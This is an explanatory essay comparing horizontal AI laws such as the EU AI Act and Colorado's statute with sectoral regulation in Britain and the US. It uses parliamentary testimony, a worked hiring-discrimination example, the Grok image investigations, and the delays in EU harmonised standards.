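# Horizontal versus sectoral AI regulation: one cross-cutting law or existing regulators?

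## What are the two approaches, and who uses them?

Governments have taken two main approaches to regulating how organisations build, sell and use artificial intelligence (AI). One is a horizontal law, a statute on AI that applies in every field, so that a hospital, a bank and a police force all follow the same law. The other is a sectoral approach, in which the regulators that already oversee medicine, finance, communications and other fields deal with AI under the laws of those fields. The European Union chose a horizontal law, the AI Act, which has been in force since August 2024. The United Kingdom and the US federal government have mostly taken the sectoral approach, while China's approach fits neither description well.

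Park (2023), in *Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation*, lists several names for this divide: "lateral" versus "modular", "bundled" versus "unbundled" and "omnibus" versus "sectoral". Park finds that the two sides disagree about where harm comes from. Supporters of a horizontal law assume that AI systems share causes of harm whatever their purpose. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, named five when it proposed the AI Act: opacity, complexity, autonomous behaviour, continuous and unpredictable adaptation, and dependence on data. Supporters of the sectoral approach, including Park, assume that the harms mostly repeat problems each field already had, so they see a biased lending model as mainly a lending problem.

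Two definitions in common use do not match. In a 2023 essay, the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, contrasted a horizontal approach (one comprehensive regulation covering the many effects of AI) with a "vertical" one (different regulations for different applications or types of AI). "Vertical" in that sense includes both a medical regulator's rule on diagnostic software and a free-standing rule on one kind of algorithm, which are quite different. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter test based on subject matter. An instrument is horizontal if it regulates AI itself, in whatever field AI is used, and sectoral if it governs a particular field, such as health or elections, and includes provisions on AI within that field. The test ignores who issued the instrument, so a financial regulator could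 in principle write a horizontal one.

### One law or many, one regulator or many

Passing one AI law and creating one AI regulator are separate choices, though people often argue about them as if they were the same proposal. A country can pass a single AI law and have a dozen existing authorities enforce it, as the EU has more or less done.

A bank that uses software to score loan applicants answers to a financial supervisor in both the EU and Britain, but only the EU supervisor has a statute about AI to apply. The EU's AI Act treats credit scoring as a sensitive use and attaches duties to it, which the bank's financial supervisor checks by default. In Britain, the financial regulator applies general financial services law. Data protection and equality law also apply there, under whole-economy regulators that each cover one issue in every field.

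Article 74 of the AI Act sets out the division of labour, which the European Commission's *Article 74* gives as amended to July 2026:

| High-risk AI system | Authority that enforces the Act |
|---|---|
| Part of a product under listed EU product-safety laws | The authority that already polices that product |
| Used by a regulated financial firm in direct connection with its financial services | The national financial supervisor |
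| Used for law enforcement, border control, justice or democratic processes | The data protection authority, or another body that meets the same legal conditions |
| Used by the EU's own institutions | The European Data Protection Supervisor |

Member states may depart from the first two rows in "appropriate circumstances" if they ensure coordination. The article names no authority for hiring or education software, so each country chooses one. Where a product law's own procedures already provide equivalent protection, they replace some of the Act's. Supervisors can also add the new work to their existing bank inspections, according to a recital reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*.

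The powers are new and specific to AI. Enforcers get full access to a developer's documentation and to the data sets used to develop a high-risk system. They can see source code only on a reasoned request, when they need it to judge whether the system complies and when tests based on the documents and data have been exhausted or proved insufficient. The AI Office, a body inside the Commission, sits above the national authorities. It supports joint investigations across borders and has its own role in overseeing general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and go into many products.

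### What the AI Act requires

The Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. The top level consists of nine banned practices, including social scoring, harmful manipulation, scraping the internet to build facial recognition databases, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The EU's 2026 amendments added the ninth ban, which covers systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material and takes effect in December 2026. The second level is high-risk systems, and the third is systems such as chatbots that have only transparency duties. The fourth level covers everything else, including most uses of AI, and the Act leaves these to voluntary measures.

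Nearly all of the law's requirements apply to high-risk systems. A system can be classed as high-risk in two ways. It may be a product, or a safety component of one, that EU product law already covers, such as a medical device, a lift or a toy. Or its use may appear on a list spanning eight fields: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. A system with a listed use is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights.

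Software that sorts CVs is one of the Commission's examples. As Park summarises the requirements, the company selling it (the developer, which the Act calls the "provider") must run a risk management system and apply data governance to its training data. It must write technical documentation, build in record-keeping, and tell the employers who will use the software what they need to know about it. The system must allow human oversight and meet standards of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The company must then put it through a conformity assessment, a formal check that it meets these requirements. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, also list a duty to monitor performance once the system is on the market, and Schwab and colleagues describe a graduated timetable for reporting serious incidents, enforced by fines. The employer,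 as deployer, has separate obligations. The 2026 amendments revised the start dates for several of the high-risk duties.

These requirements are the same for a CV sorter and an exam marker, which makes the law horizontal but also explains why they are so general. A requirement like "accuracy" means little until somebody sets a number or a test. The Act leaves most of that to harmonised standards, which are European technical standards. A product that follows them is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement. The Carnegie Endowment noticed early on how much this moves the real decisions from the statute to standards bodies, where industry has historically led the work.

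### The United Kingdom's principles without a statute

Britain's approach dates from a white paper of March 2023, the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), which ministers published under Rishi Sunak's Conservative government. It gave existing regulators five principles to apply to AI within their own fields:

- safety: a system should be secure and work reliably for as long as it is in use
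- transparency: people should be able to learn when and how an organisation uses AI and, to a degree that suits the risk, why it reached a decision
- fairness: a system should not discriminate unfairly or undermine anyone's legal rights
- accountability: it should be clear who answers for a system at each stage of its life
- contestability: people should have a way to challenge a harmful decision

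The white paper's principles had no legal force. The government expected to require regulators "to have due regard" to them when parliamentary time allowed, but would drop the idea if monitoring showed that the framework worked without it. The white paper created no new rights or routes to redress at that stage, so people harmed by an AI decision had the same remedies as before.

Ministers accepted that regulators would need help from central government. They planned functions inside government to monitor how the framework was working, assess AI risks across the economy, and scan for new trends and gaps. These functions would also support test schemes for new products, inform businesses and the public, and keep British rules compatible with foreign ones. These are the tasks of a coordinating body, which supports and aligns existing regulators without replacing them.

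Why not legislate? The government's main reason was speed of change. It argued that rigid new requirements could hold back innovation and make it harder to respond as the technology moved, and that legislating too early risked undue burdens on business. It also thought that a law about AI would aim at the wrong object. Risk depends on use, and a whole sector or technology is too coarse a unit to regulate. Software that spots superficial scratches on machinery is low-risk even inside critical infrastructure, and a chatbot for an online clothes shop needs different treatment from a similar chatbot in medical diagnosis. (The AI Act also classifies largely by use, so this argument tells against a crude horizontal law more than against the EU's.)

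The government argued separately against creating a new AI regulator. It said existing regulators were best placed to analyse risk in detail in their own areas, and that an AI regulator working across all those areas would bring "complexity and confusion" and probably conflict with their work.

The white paper described the existing law as a complex patchwork and conceded that some AI risks arise across regulators' remits or in the gaps between them. It gave the example of a fictional company, AI Fairness Insurance Limited, that wants to set premiums with an algorithm. The firm might have to comply with data protection, equality and consumer protection law as well as the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, and it had little help in working out which rules applied.

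Three years later, the design had changed little in form. Schwab and colleagues found sixteen British instruments bearing on general-purpose AI by July 2026. Only two were binding law, and both were sectoral. Under their subject-matter test, the white paper itself counts as horizontal because its principles cover AI in every field, although its whole purpose was to support a sectoral approach.

### The United States: federal agencies and state laws

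The United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute. Prabhakar and colleagues report that, as of August 2026, federal agencies apply their existing legal powers, a federal standards agency publishes a voluntary risk management framework, and the states supply many of the binding rules for specific uses. Presidents have tried to steer these efforts by executive order. President Biden's main order directed federal action on AI safety, security and civil rights, but the new administration revoked it in January 2025. The Carnegie Endowment had warned in 2023 that policy based on agencies reinterpreting old statutes can reverse at the next election, as it already had with the duty to explain credit decisions made by algorithm.

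The Trump administration wants to keep the sectoral design at federal level and restrain the states. A December 2025 executive order, described in the National Governors Association's *In Summary*, criticised state laws as a patchwork and directed officials to draft recommendations for Congress. The resulting White House document, *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), was published on 20 March and proposes no new federal AI regulator. It would rely on existing expertise and industry-led standards in each sector, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Administration Releases National AI Policy Framework*, and Congress would override state AI laws that "impose undue burdens". *White House Releases National Legislative Policy Framework for AI*, from the law firm Wiley, says states would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and child safety, their zoning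 powers, and control over their own use of AI. The framework is not yet binding. CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that it makes recommendations to Congress and gives the executive branch no instructions.

Colorado shows how hard it can be for a state to put a cross-sector AI law into effect. Its legislature passed a broad one in 2024. A lawsuit in federal court followed, and the state's attorney general confirmed that he would not enforce the law while a replacement was pending, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) describes the 2024 law as "never implemented" and its successor as narrower.

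The governor signed that successor, Senate Bill 26-189, on 14 May 2026, and its main duties start on 1 January 2027. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the law covers technology that processes personal data and materially influences a decision about someone's education, job, housing, credit, insurance, health care or public benefits. This definition is broad enough to include a fairly simple scoring program. Developers must give deployers documentation on intended uses, training data and known limits. Deployers must tell people when they are dealing with such a system and, within 30 days of an adverse decision, explain its role in plain language. The person can then correct factual errors in the data and ask for a meaningful human review.

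Colorado also combines the two choices differently from the EU. It has one cross-sector law, enforced mainly by the attorney general. The law gives individuals no new right to sue. Until 2030, the attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix a violation, where a fix is possible, before taking enforcement action. Certain organisations are exempt to the extent that they comply with other legal obligations, which leaves some role for sectoral law.

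It is unclear how firmly the state will enforce it. Interim draft rules of 6 October 2026 kept the January start date, while the attorney general's department said it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that such a statement does not bind later enforcement decisions, and asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties. California's new rules on automated decisions start on the same day in January and cover much the same kind of software, but they sit under the state's consumer privacy law, which applies across the whole economy.

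### China's rules for kinds of algorithm

China began by regulating particular technologies. By 2023, when the Carnegie Endowment compared it with the EU, it had issued binding rules on recommendation algorithms and then on "deep synthesis", the generation of images, audio and other content. Each set of rules imposed duties that suited only its own technology. The recommendation rules banned price discrimination and overly demanding workloads for delivery drivers, and required companies to "vigorously disseminate positive energy". The deep synthesis rules required a person's consent before anyone manipulated their face or voice.

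These laws are specifically about AI, so they are not sectoral in the British sense, but each covers one type of algorithm, so they are not fully horizontal either. They share a registry, which the recommendation rules created and the deep synthesis rules reused. Both sets of rules require developers to file information there on matters such as training data and security risks. Officials thus have one database across several laws and could add more kinds of algorithm without building a new system each time.

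The Carnegie Endowment took the registry as evidence that neither approach can stand alone. It argued that a purely horizontal law cannot be specific enough for every application, while many separate rules create a "compliance mess". It thought the choice depends on a country's institutions. A horizontal law needs a legislature able to keep amending it and standards bodies that resist capture by industry, while vertical rules need agencies with money, technical staff and the habit of coordinating. Carnegie based this judgement on two young regimes, one of them still a draft, and its analysis is more useful for deciding how to mix the approaches than which should lead.

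### How common is each approach?

The best count comes from Schwab and colleagues, who examined twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, the UK, Japan, India and Brazil, that host no developer of the most capable models. They found 101 instruments on general-purpose AI, containing 382 provisions. Sectoral instruments made up about a quarter on either measure, with 25 instruments and 97 provisions. Financial services had the most provisions (21), followed by digital services (17) and criminal law (12). Ten jurisdictions had no sectoral instruments.

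The three-to-one ratio of horizontal to sectoral instruments includes guidance, strategies and unpassed bills, so it does not show that horizontal law prevails by that margin. Only 22 percent of the provisions are in binding law. Japan and Kenya have horizontal instruments in all four areas that the study covered (risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting), but none of those instruments are binding. The researchers recorded one provision for each section of a text, so the totals measure how densely a government has written rather than how strong the duties are. They did not examine compliance or enforcement. They chose the sample for its range, did not claim that it represents the world, and left out American and Chinese instruments.

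The study is also a limited basis for comparing the two approaches, because it included only texts aimed at general-purpose AI or its particular risks. Sectoral regulators ordinarily apply existing laws, such as a thirty-year-old equality or medical devices law, to new AI products, and the study does not count this. The ten jurisdictions where it found no sectoral instruments may have plenty of sectoral law that applies to AI.

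Schwab and colleagues identified 144 public bodies with some role in governing AI, and nearly four in five existed before they took on that role. Thirty-three were sectoral regulators, fifteen were data protection authorities, and only nine were dedicated AI regulators.

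## Which approach leaves fewer harms uncovered?

Supporters of a horizontal law argue that sector regulators leave coverage gaps, meaning harms that no regulator has both the duty and the power to address. Some uses of AI belong to no regulated sector, and others fall between two regulated sectors. Much of the evidence comes from Britain, where a committee of both Houses of Parliament spent more than a year asking witnesses where the gaps are.

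Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and data, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights in October 2025 that Britain regulates AI "only incidentally and not well". The quotation comes from the committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2025), a transcript that witnesses had not yet had the chance to correct. He named employment, recruitment, benefits and tax administration as fields where AI has a large impact and there is no regulator. Education has regulators, but their remits do not explicitly cover technology in schools. Outside safety fields such as medicine, very few rules apply to developing, hosting, selling or buying AI.

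Birtwistle also gave a reason to expect more gaps. Much sector law works by licensing people, such as drivers, doctors and advisers, and giving them incentives to look after the people they serve. When software does the job, there is no licensed person to respond to those incentives. This is a good argument for updating sector law, but a weaker one for a horizontal law, because Parliament can write rules for software within a sector, as it did for self-driving cars in 2024.

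Mary-Ann Stephenson chairs the Equality and Human Rights Commission, Britain's equality regulator. In February 2026 she described a case from social security, which she considers less well regulated than health care. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, had used AI to look for people who claimed child benefit after leaving the country. In 63% of the cases she described, the person had not left permanently, according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026). She blamed the data, because a parent might have come home over the land border between Ireland and Northern Ireland or never taken the flight.

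The AI Act lists decisions about public benefits as high-risk, so it looks better suited to a case like this, provided the software counts as AI under the Act. HMRC's check might not count if it did little more than match one database against another. A law about AI will leave out plenty of harmful software that is too simple to meet its definition.

For other products, it is unclear which regulator is responsible. Andrew Breeze of Ofcom, the communications regulator, told the committee that somebody would have to work out who handles a companion chatbot and who handles a therapy chatbot. The two may run on the same model and say similar things to a lonely user, but the companion chatbot looks like an online service and the therapy chatbot looks like health care.

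### Laws that already apply everywhere

Asked what none of the regulators covered, Breeze replied that "nothing immediately springs to mind", because the other two regulators giving evidence that day work across the whole economy. William Malcolm of the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, said his remit covers any processing of personal data, from training a model to running an app on someone's phone. The Equality Act covers employers and service providers in every field, and consumer law covers businesses that sell to the public. On this view, the law still applies in the fields that Birtwistle identified as having no regulator of their own. In recruitment, for example, a biased or secretive recruiter is still breaking the law.

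This reply works for harms that involve personal data, discrimination or unfair trading, but less well for foundation models, the large models on which other products are built. Malcolm accepted that there are "open questions around foundation models" and that people's right to have their data deleted is hard to apply to a model that cannot delete it. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, a civil society group, complained to the same inquiry that existing British laws protect people unevenly across sectors and stages of development, according to the CADE Project's *ECNL urges UK to close regulatory gaps on AI*.

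Some harms go uncovered because lawmakers chose to leave them out. Breeze said he knew of no British body that regulates lawful disinformation, whether a person or a machine wrote it. Parliament excluded harmful but legal content from the Online Safety Act, except where it harms children. The EU has rules on disinformation, but they are in its Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms. A horizontal AI law would not have settled whether to regulate lawful disinformation in either place.

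A general law also burdens harmless uses. The AI Act mostly avoids this by classifying systems by use, but within its list of sensitive uses, a system that profiles people always counts as high-risk, however small the danger. A small firm's modest tool for sorting applicants must therefore meet the same basic requirements as one that screens millions. Stephenson preferred to fund existing regulators properly, help them work together, and add rules where they find gaps.

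### One hiring tool under three sets of laws

Suppose a retailer receives 1,000 applications for warehouse jobs. It buys software that scores each CV and shows a recruiter the hundred with the highest scores. The software was trained on the retailer's past hires, and it marks people down for gaps in employment, which lowers the scores of women who took time out to raise children. One of them ranks 640th and gets a rejection email without anyone having read her CV.

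Under the AI Act, the developer's duties start before the sale. It must examine its training data for likely bias, and a careful check could reveal the problem with employment gaps. It must also meet the other requirements for high-risk systems, including a conformity assessment. For hiring software, the developer does this assessment itself, without an outside body, and then registers the system in an EU database.

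The retailer, as deployer, must follow the developer's instructions and assign oversight to someone with the training and authority to overrule the software. It must keep the system's logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system. The country's chosen authority enforces these duties and can fine the retailer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

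The rejected applicant can ask the retailer to explain the software's role and the main elements of the decision. She can also complain to the authority. The Act gives her no compensation, so she would seek it under national equality law or EU data protection law, where the explanation could be useful evidence.

Almost none of this applies yet, because the EU's 2026 amendments postponed the high-risk duties for listed uses, including hiring, until December 2027. The delay covers the developer's checks and paperwork as well as the retailer's duties on oversight, logs and notice. The right to an explanation exists only for high-risk systems, so she probably cannot rely on it before then either. But the ban on emotion recognition at work, which the European Commission reads as covering recruitment, has applied since February 2025. The developer therefore cannot sell a version that scores candidates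 on how cheerful they seem in a video interview.

**In Britain**, she can use two laws. The Equality Act 2010 prohibits indirect discrimination, which occurs when an employer applies a practice to everyone that puts women at a particular disadvantage and cannot show that it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. The retailer is liable even though it did not write the software. The developer is mostly outside this law because it neither employs her nor provides her with a service.

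Data protection law applies to both companies when they process personal data. The retailer would normally have to assess the risks to applicants beforehand and tell them about significant automated decisions. Because nobody read the applicant's CV, she has a good argument that the software alone made the decision. If so, she could contest it and ask for a person to review it. Birtwistle complained that the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 makes it easier to automate decisions without people's consent. Malcolm answered that the safeguards remain and that the ICO must write a code on how to apply them.

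The ICO enforces data protection law and the Equality and Human Rights Commission enforces equality law, but in practice much depends on the applicant. If she suspects discrimination and can pay for the case, she can take the retailer to an employment tribunal and win compensation. Stephenson described an Uber Eats driver who could not log on to work because facial recognition software, which was worse at recognising black faces, did not recognise him. The only clear route to redress he could find was court, which he could not have afforded without the commission's support. The commission's budget has been frozen for years, so it can support few such cases.

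**US federal law** leaves even more to her. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 applies to employers with at least fifteen workers. It bars them from using a selection method that disproportionately excludes women, unless the method is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Under a 1978 rule of thumb, federal agencies have long treated a group's selection rate as suspicious if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. If 72 of 600 men and 28 of 400 women reach the recruiter, the rates are 12% and 7%. The women's rate is about 58% of the men's, well below the four-fifths threshold.

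She must first file a charge with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, usually within 180 or 300 days depending on the state, and can then sue. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to cases that rest on disproportionate effects. The order left the statute in place, so a private lawsuit is still possible, but she should expect less help from the government. No general federal rule requires the retailer to tell her that software ranked her. (Colorado's new law will require that from January 2027.)

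Title VII covers employers, employment agencies and unions, and does not mention software companies. Derek Mobley, a rejected job applicant, sued Workday, which sells hiring software, and his case has tested whether the law applies to such companies. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let him argue that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, and in May 2025 she allowed his age discrimination claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants. If the agent argument succeeds, anti-discrimination law would apply to some developers without a new AI statute.

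All three legal systems prohibit the same discrimination, so strictly speaking there is no gap in coverage. But the AI Act makes the developer look for discrimination before anyone loses a job, while a British or American case will usually start with a complaint, and the person affected may not know they have grounds for one.

The gap is clearer for a tool whose rankings are close to random. If it is equally unfair to men and women of every background, discrimination law in Britain and the US offers little protection. British data protection law might help because it requires fair processing, but the AI Act's accuracy requirement addresses the problem directly.

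### The Grok images

At the start of 2026, users of Elon Musk's social network X were asking the account of Grok, a chatbot made by his company xAI, for sexualised images of real people, including children, and sharing the results. Neither approach had a rule that fully fitted this behaviour. British and European authorities opened investigations within weeks.

| Date in 2026 | Where | What happened |
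|---|---|---|
| 5 January | UK | Ofcom contacts X and gives it four days to explain itself |
| 12 January | UK | Ofcom opens a formal investigation into X |
| 15 January | UK | Ofcom reports that X says it has stopped the Grok account from making intimate images |
| 26 January | EU | The European Commission opens an investigation |
| 3 February | UK | The ICO opens an investigation into X and xAI |
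| 6 February | UK | Creating such images, or asking for them, becomes a criminal offence |
| 16 June | EU | The European Parliament approves a ban on AI systems that make them |
| 14 October | UK | Ofcom announces that its investigation has reached the deciding phase |
| December | EU | The ban takes effect |

Ofcom could move within a week because X is a platform where users share content with each other, which the Online Safety Act plainly covers. When it opened the case, Ofcom (2026) said it would examine whether X had assessed the risk to British users, including before any significant change to its service. It would also check whether X had taken steps to prevent people in Britain from seeing illegal images and had removed those images quickly. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in the most serious cases a court can order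 internet providers to block a site.

Ofcom had less power over the standalone Grok service. In its statement of 3 February, it explained that the Act does not regulate a chatbot that lets users interact only with the chatbot itself, does not search multiple websites or databases, and cannot generate pornography. Even when the Act covers a chatbot, it leaves out much of what the chatbot produces. Ofcom could consider whether standalone Grok had proper age checks for pornography, but it could not investigate the creation of illegal images there. If the same model made the same illegal image on X and in the standalone service, Ofcom could pursue the company only over the one on X. The next day, Breeze told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that chatbots and image generators were among the "edge cases" that were either at the unclear boundary of Ofcom's remit or outside it.

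This was a real coverage gap for Ofcom, but other British law applied. The ICO is investigating how xAI developed Grok and how it is used, including whether the company had safeguards against making harmful images from personal data. Defenders of existing law say the system should work this way, with a whole-economy regulator covering what a sector regulator cannot. The ICO's investigation began about a month after Ofcom first contacted X. The new criminal offence applies to the person who makes or requests an image, which provides some deterrence but does not require the developer to change its product.

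The EU's horizontal law did no better at first. In January the AI Act banned eight practices, but not this one, so the Commission opened its investigation under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law for platforms. Lawmakers then had to amend the AI Act. The European Parliament gave the amendment its final approval by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, in the same package that postponed the duties for high-risk systems.

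That vote came a little over five months after Ofcom opened its investigation, and the ban started almost six months later. This is fast for EU legislation, partly through luck. In November 2025, the Commission had proposed amending the Act for unrelated reasons, so a suitable bill was already under way. Without one, the ban might have taken much longer.

Still, the amended Act covers something that Ofcom's powers did not in February. The ban applies to the AI system itself, so it holds whether a user sees the image on a social network or in a private chat. A list of banned practices can only include harms that somebody has thought of, but once lawmakers add one, they do not have to ban it separately for each kind of service.

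Britain started faster, but nine months after opening its investigation into X, Ofcom had not decided whether the company had broken the law. In September Ofcom warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes. By mid-October X had met its agreed targets for reviewing reports of suspected hate and terrorist content more quickly, and had fixed a gap in its age checks. But Grok was still producing sexualised images on request, even when users said that the person shown had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), which cited Reuters.

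### Approval before release, and the call for an AI Bill

Could a regulator have stopped Grok's image feature before anyone used it? Baroness Chakrabarti, a member of the Joint Committee, compared AI to medicines, which she said can do great good and great damage, and said no developed country would leave medicines without a dedicated regulator. In February, she asked the witnesses whether any of them could refuse prior approval for a new AI product. Stephenson said her commission could not. Malcolm said organisations must consult the ICO about some high-risk uses of data, but that the ICO has "no veto as such".

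The medicines comparison supports a horizontal law less clearly than it seems to. Medicines regulation is sectoral, and it is one of the strictest systems of prior approval. The AI Act, which is horizontal, lets the developer of a hiring tool certify its own product. A government that wants regulators to approve risky AI in advance could give that power to sector regulators or to a new AI authority, but the EU's law mostly does neither for the high-risk uses it lists.

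The Joint Committee on Human Rights wants Britain to go further. In its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September, it called the law "patchy and confused". It found that many regulators deal with some AI harms but no single body coordinates them, which leaves people harmed and without redress. It also objected that large developers can pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, even though those organisations often have fewer resources and are less able to spot the risks. The hiring example fits this complaint because in Britain the retailer is responsible for a fault that only the developer may be able to find.

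In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights said that British law applies mainly at the point of deployment and that regulators cannot test systems before release or block dangerous ones. It called for an AI Bill with duties along the whole supply chain, lighter for low-risk systems and heavier for high-risk ones. Organisations would have to say when they use AI in ways that significantly affect people. A single independent regulator would monitor harms, take complaints, write codes of practice and punish violations.

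The report makes twenty formal recommendations, according to *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026). They include bans on subliminal techniques, emotional inference and inappropriate profiling, and prior approval for systems that pose a high risk to human rights. The committee suggested the EU's AI Act as a possible starting point for the duties on developers and deployers, but its chair, Alex Sobel, said that no country's current approach is fit for purpose. Because the Act's high-risk duties had been postponed, the committee had no record of their enforcement to examine.

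Its case is strongest on two points that the regulators themselves conceded, the limits on Ofcom's remit and the lack of any power to refuse approval. A new regulator is less clearly the right remedy for weak redress. A tribunal claimant who cannot afford a lawyer might gain as much from a better-funded equality commission, which is roughly what Stephenson asked for.

The government's reply was due by 14 November 2026 but had not appeared by 1 December. That day, campaign groups published the Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), which urged the prime minister to introduce the bill.

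## Which approach makes better use of expertise and keeps rules consistent?

Sector regulators know the products they oversee, the firms that make them and what happens when the products fail. A medical regulator can judge whether software that finds 94% of tumours is good enough, because it knows how many tumours doctors find without the software and what a missed one means for the patient. A law that covers both tumour detection and exam marking can only require an "appropriate" level of accuracy, as the AI Act does.

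According to the consultancy Deloitte, OpenAI, Google and Meta supported sector-specific rules too, in submissions on AI regulation in Australia. They argued that AI systems differ so much between fields that regulating them takes deep knowledge of each field. These developers also have a commercial reason to prefer such rules, which fall mainly on the companies that use their models.

A regulator with medical expertise may still not understand why a model trained on one hospital's scanner fails on another's. People who do are scarce and expensive, and under a sectoral approach every regulator needs some. Britain has at least 13 regulators whose remits touch on AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*.

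### Regulators' staff and budgets

The regulators who appeared before the Joint Committee on Human Rights in February 2026 had very unequal resources. Ofcom has about 100 technology experts and about 60 specialists in AI and machine learning, and Breeze said it could meet the challenge. (Its online safety work covers an estimated 150,000 services, so even this team has to choose where to look.)

The Equality and Human Rights Commission's entire budget has been £17.1 million since 2012, when that was the minimum it needed to carry out its legal functions. Stephenson described this as a 35% cut over ten years, during which the commission also took on new work such as gender pay gap reporting. She expected a small increase in the coming year. The government had said it would talk to regulators about their future capacity before its spending review, but she said it had not done so with the commission.

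Stephenson said the commission lacked capacity more than powers. It can already examine the data behind a system that seems to discriminate, if it has someone to do the work. The Data (Use and Access) Act will partly ease this problem for the ICO by letting it make a company pay for a technical report by an outside expert. ICO staff will still need to know what to request and how to judge whether the report is reliable.

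Ofcom shows that a sector regulator can build an AI team if it has the money. If thirteen regulators tried to do this, they would compete for the same people, and those with frozen budgets would probably be outbid.

Applying a horizontal law still requires sector knowledge. Under the EU's AI Act, some high-risk systems need to be assessed by an outside body. The Digital Omnibus on AI (European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026), which amended the Act, lists codes that these bodies use when they apply for approval. Some codes refer to a product law, such as the one on medical devices, and others to a kind of AI, such as systems that process images. A body that wants to assess software that reads medical scans therefore needs to be competent in both medical devices and image-processing AI.

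### A coordinating body or a single regulator?

Computer Weekly reported that the regulators at the February hearing preferred a coordinating body to a single "super-regulator". Their statements in the transcript are more cautious. Breeze said that *if* there were a coordinating body, Ofcom would want it to delegate matters within Ofcom's expertise. He thought the choice depended on what AI most resembles. Governments leave general-purpose technologies such as electricity mostly to each field's regulators, whereas medicines have a regulator of their own. Stephenson argued that AI "is not one thing", since it includes both a police facial recognition tool and a general chatbot. Both called it a live debate. They were also being asked whether a new body should take over some of their work, so they had an interest in the answer.

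Britain already has a modest form of coordination in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, set up in July 2020. The forum now brings together four regulators, including Ofcom and the ICO, to share knowledge and develop common views on matters such as algorithms. The equality commission, the regulator most concerned with discrimination, is not a member, although it worked with the forum on one project about fairness in AI.

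Proposals for a stronger version often use a "hub-and-spoke" design. A central hub employs the scarce technical staff, watches for gaps and settles which regulator handles each issue, while the existing regulators (the spokes) keep their powers and make the regulatory decisions. In Australia, Deloitte found submissions proposing a cross-agency model that would include both regulators and industry. The EU already has part of this design, because national authorities can call on a scientific panel of AI experts, though they may have to pay for the experts' time.

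A shared hub of expertise could save each regulator from hiring a full team, but it cannot fix bad sectoral laws. According to openparliament.ca, Brent Mittelstadt, an Oxford researcher on AI ethics, told Canadian legislators that he could imagine either model working, given enough expertise, money and willingness to reform the sectoral rules. He favoured a general regulator for data problems, which recur across sectors, and sector regulators for problems specific to one kind of AI.

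### Harmonised standards and the postponement

The AI Act relies on harmonised standards to address the criticism that it is vague. For a CV sorter, a standard could spell out "accuracy" by listing the error rates to measure, setting a method for choosing the test data and requiring separate results for men and women.

The European Commission asks two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards, and their joint committee on AI produces drafts. National members and other interested parties comment at a stage called the Enquiry, and a formal vote normally follows. After publication, the Commission checks whether the standard accurately reflects the Act, according to its *General FAQ*. The law does not presume that a system following the standard complies until the Commission lists the standard in the EU's Official Journal. A company may ignore the standard, but must then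 show by other means that it meets the Act's requirements.

The standards have taken much longer than planned. The Commission requested them in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025, and later moved the deadline to August 2026, according to a presentation published by the Council of the EU. The first high-risk duties were due to start that same month, so companies could have received the standards only as the duties took effect. Adam Leon Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium and follows the work closely, described heated disputes among hundreds of experts over working methods and participation. In a separate account, he also blamed the complexity of the task, the need for consensus in an unusually large and diverse committee, and requirements in the Act that no existing standard covered.

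In October 2025, the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC adopted an exceptional fast track. After a successful Enquiry, they can skip the formal vote and leave the comments for the next version, according to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). This saves time, but a standard may be published with a fault that an expert found during the Enquiry. A standard on quality management followed in July 2026 and took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

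The Omnibus gives late standards as a reason for postponing the high-risk duties, together with late guidance and the slow creation of national authorities. These are its main dates:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify where product laws already give enough protection to replace particular AI Act duties |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties start for listed uses such as hiring (originally 2 August 2026) |
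| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties start for AI in regulated products (originally 2 August 2027) |
| 2 August 2030 | Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply |

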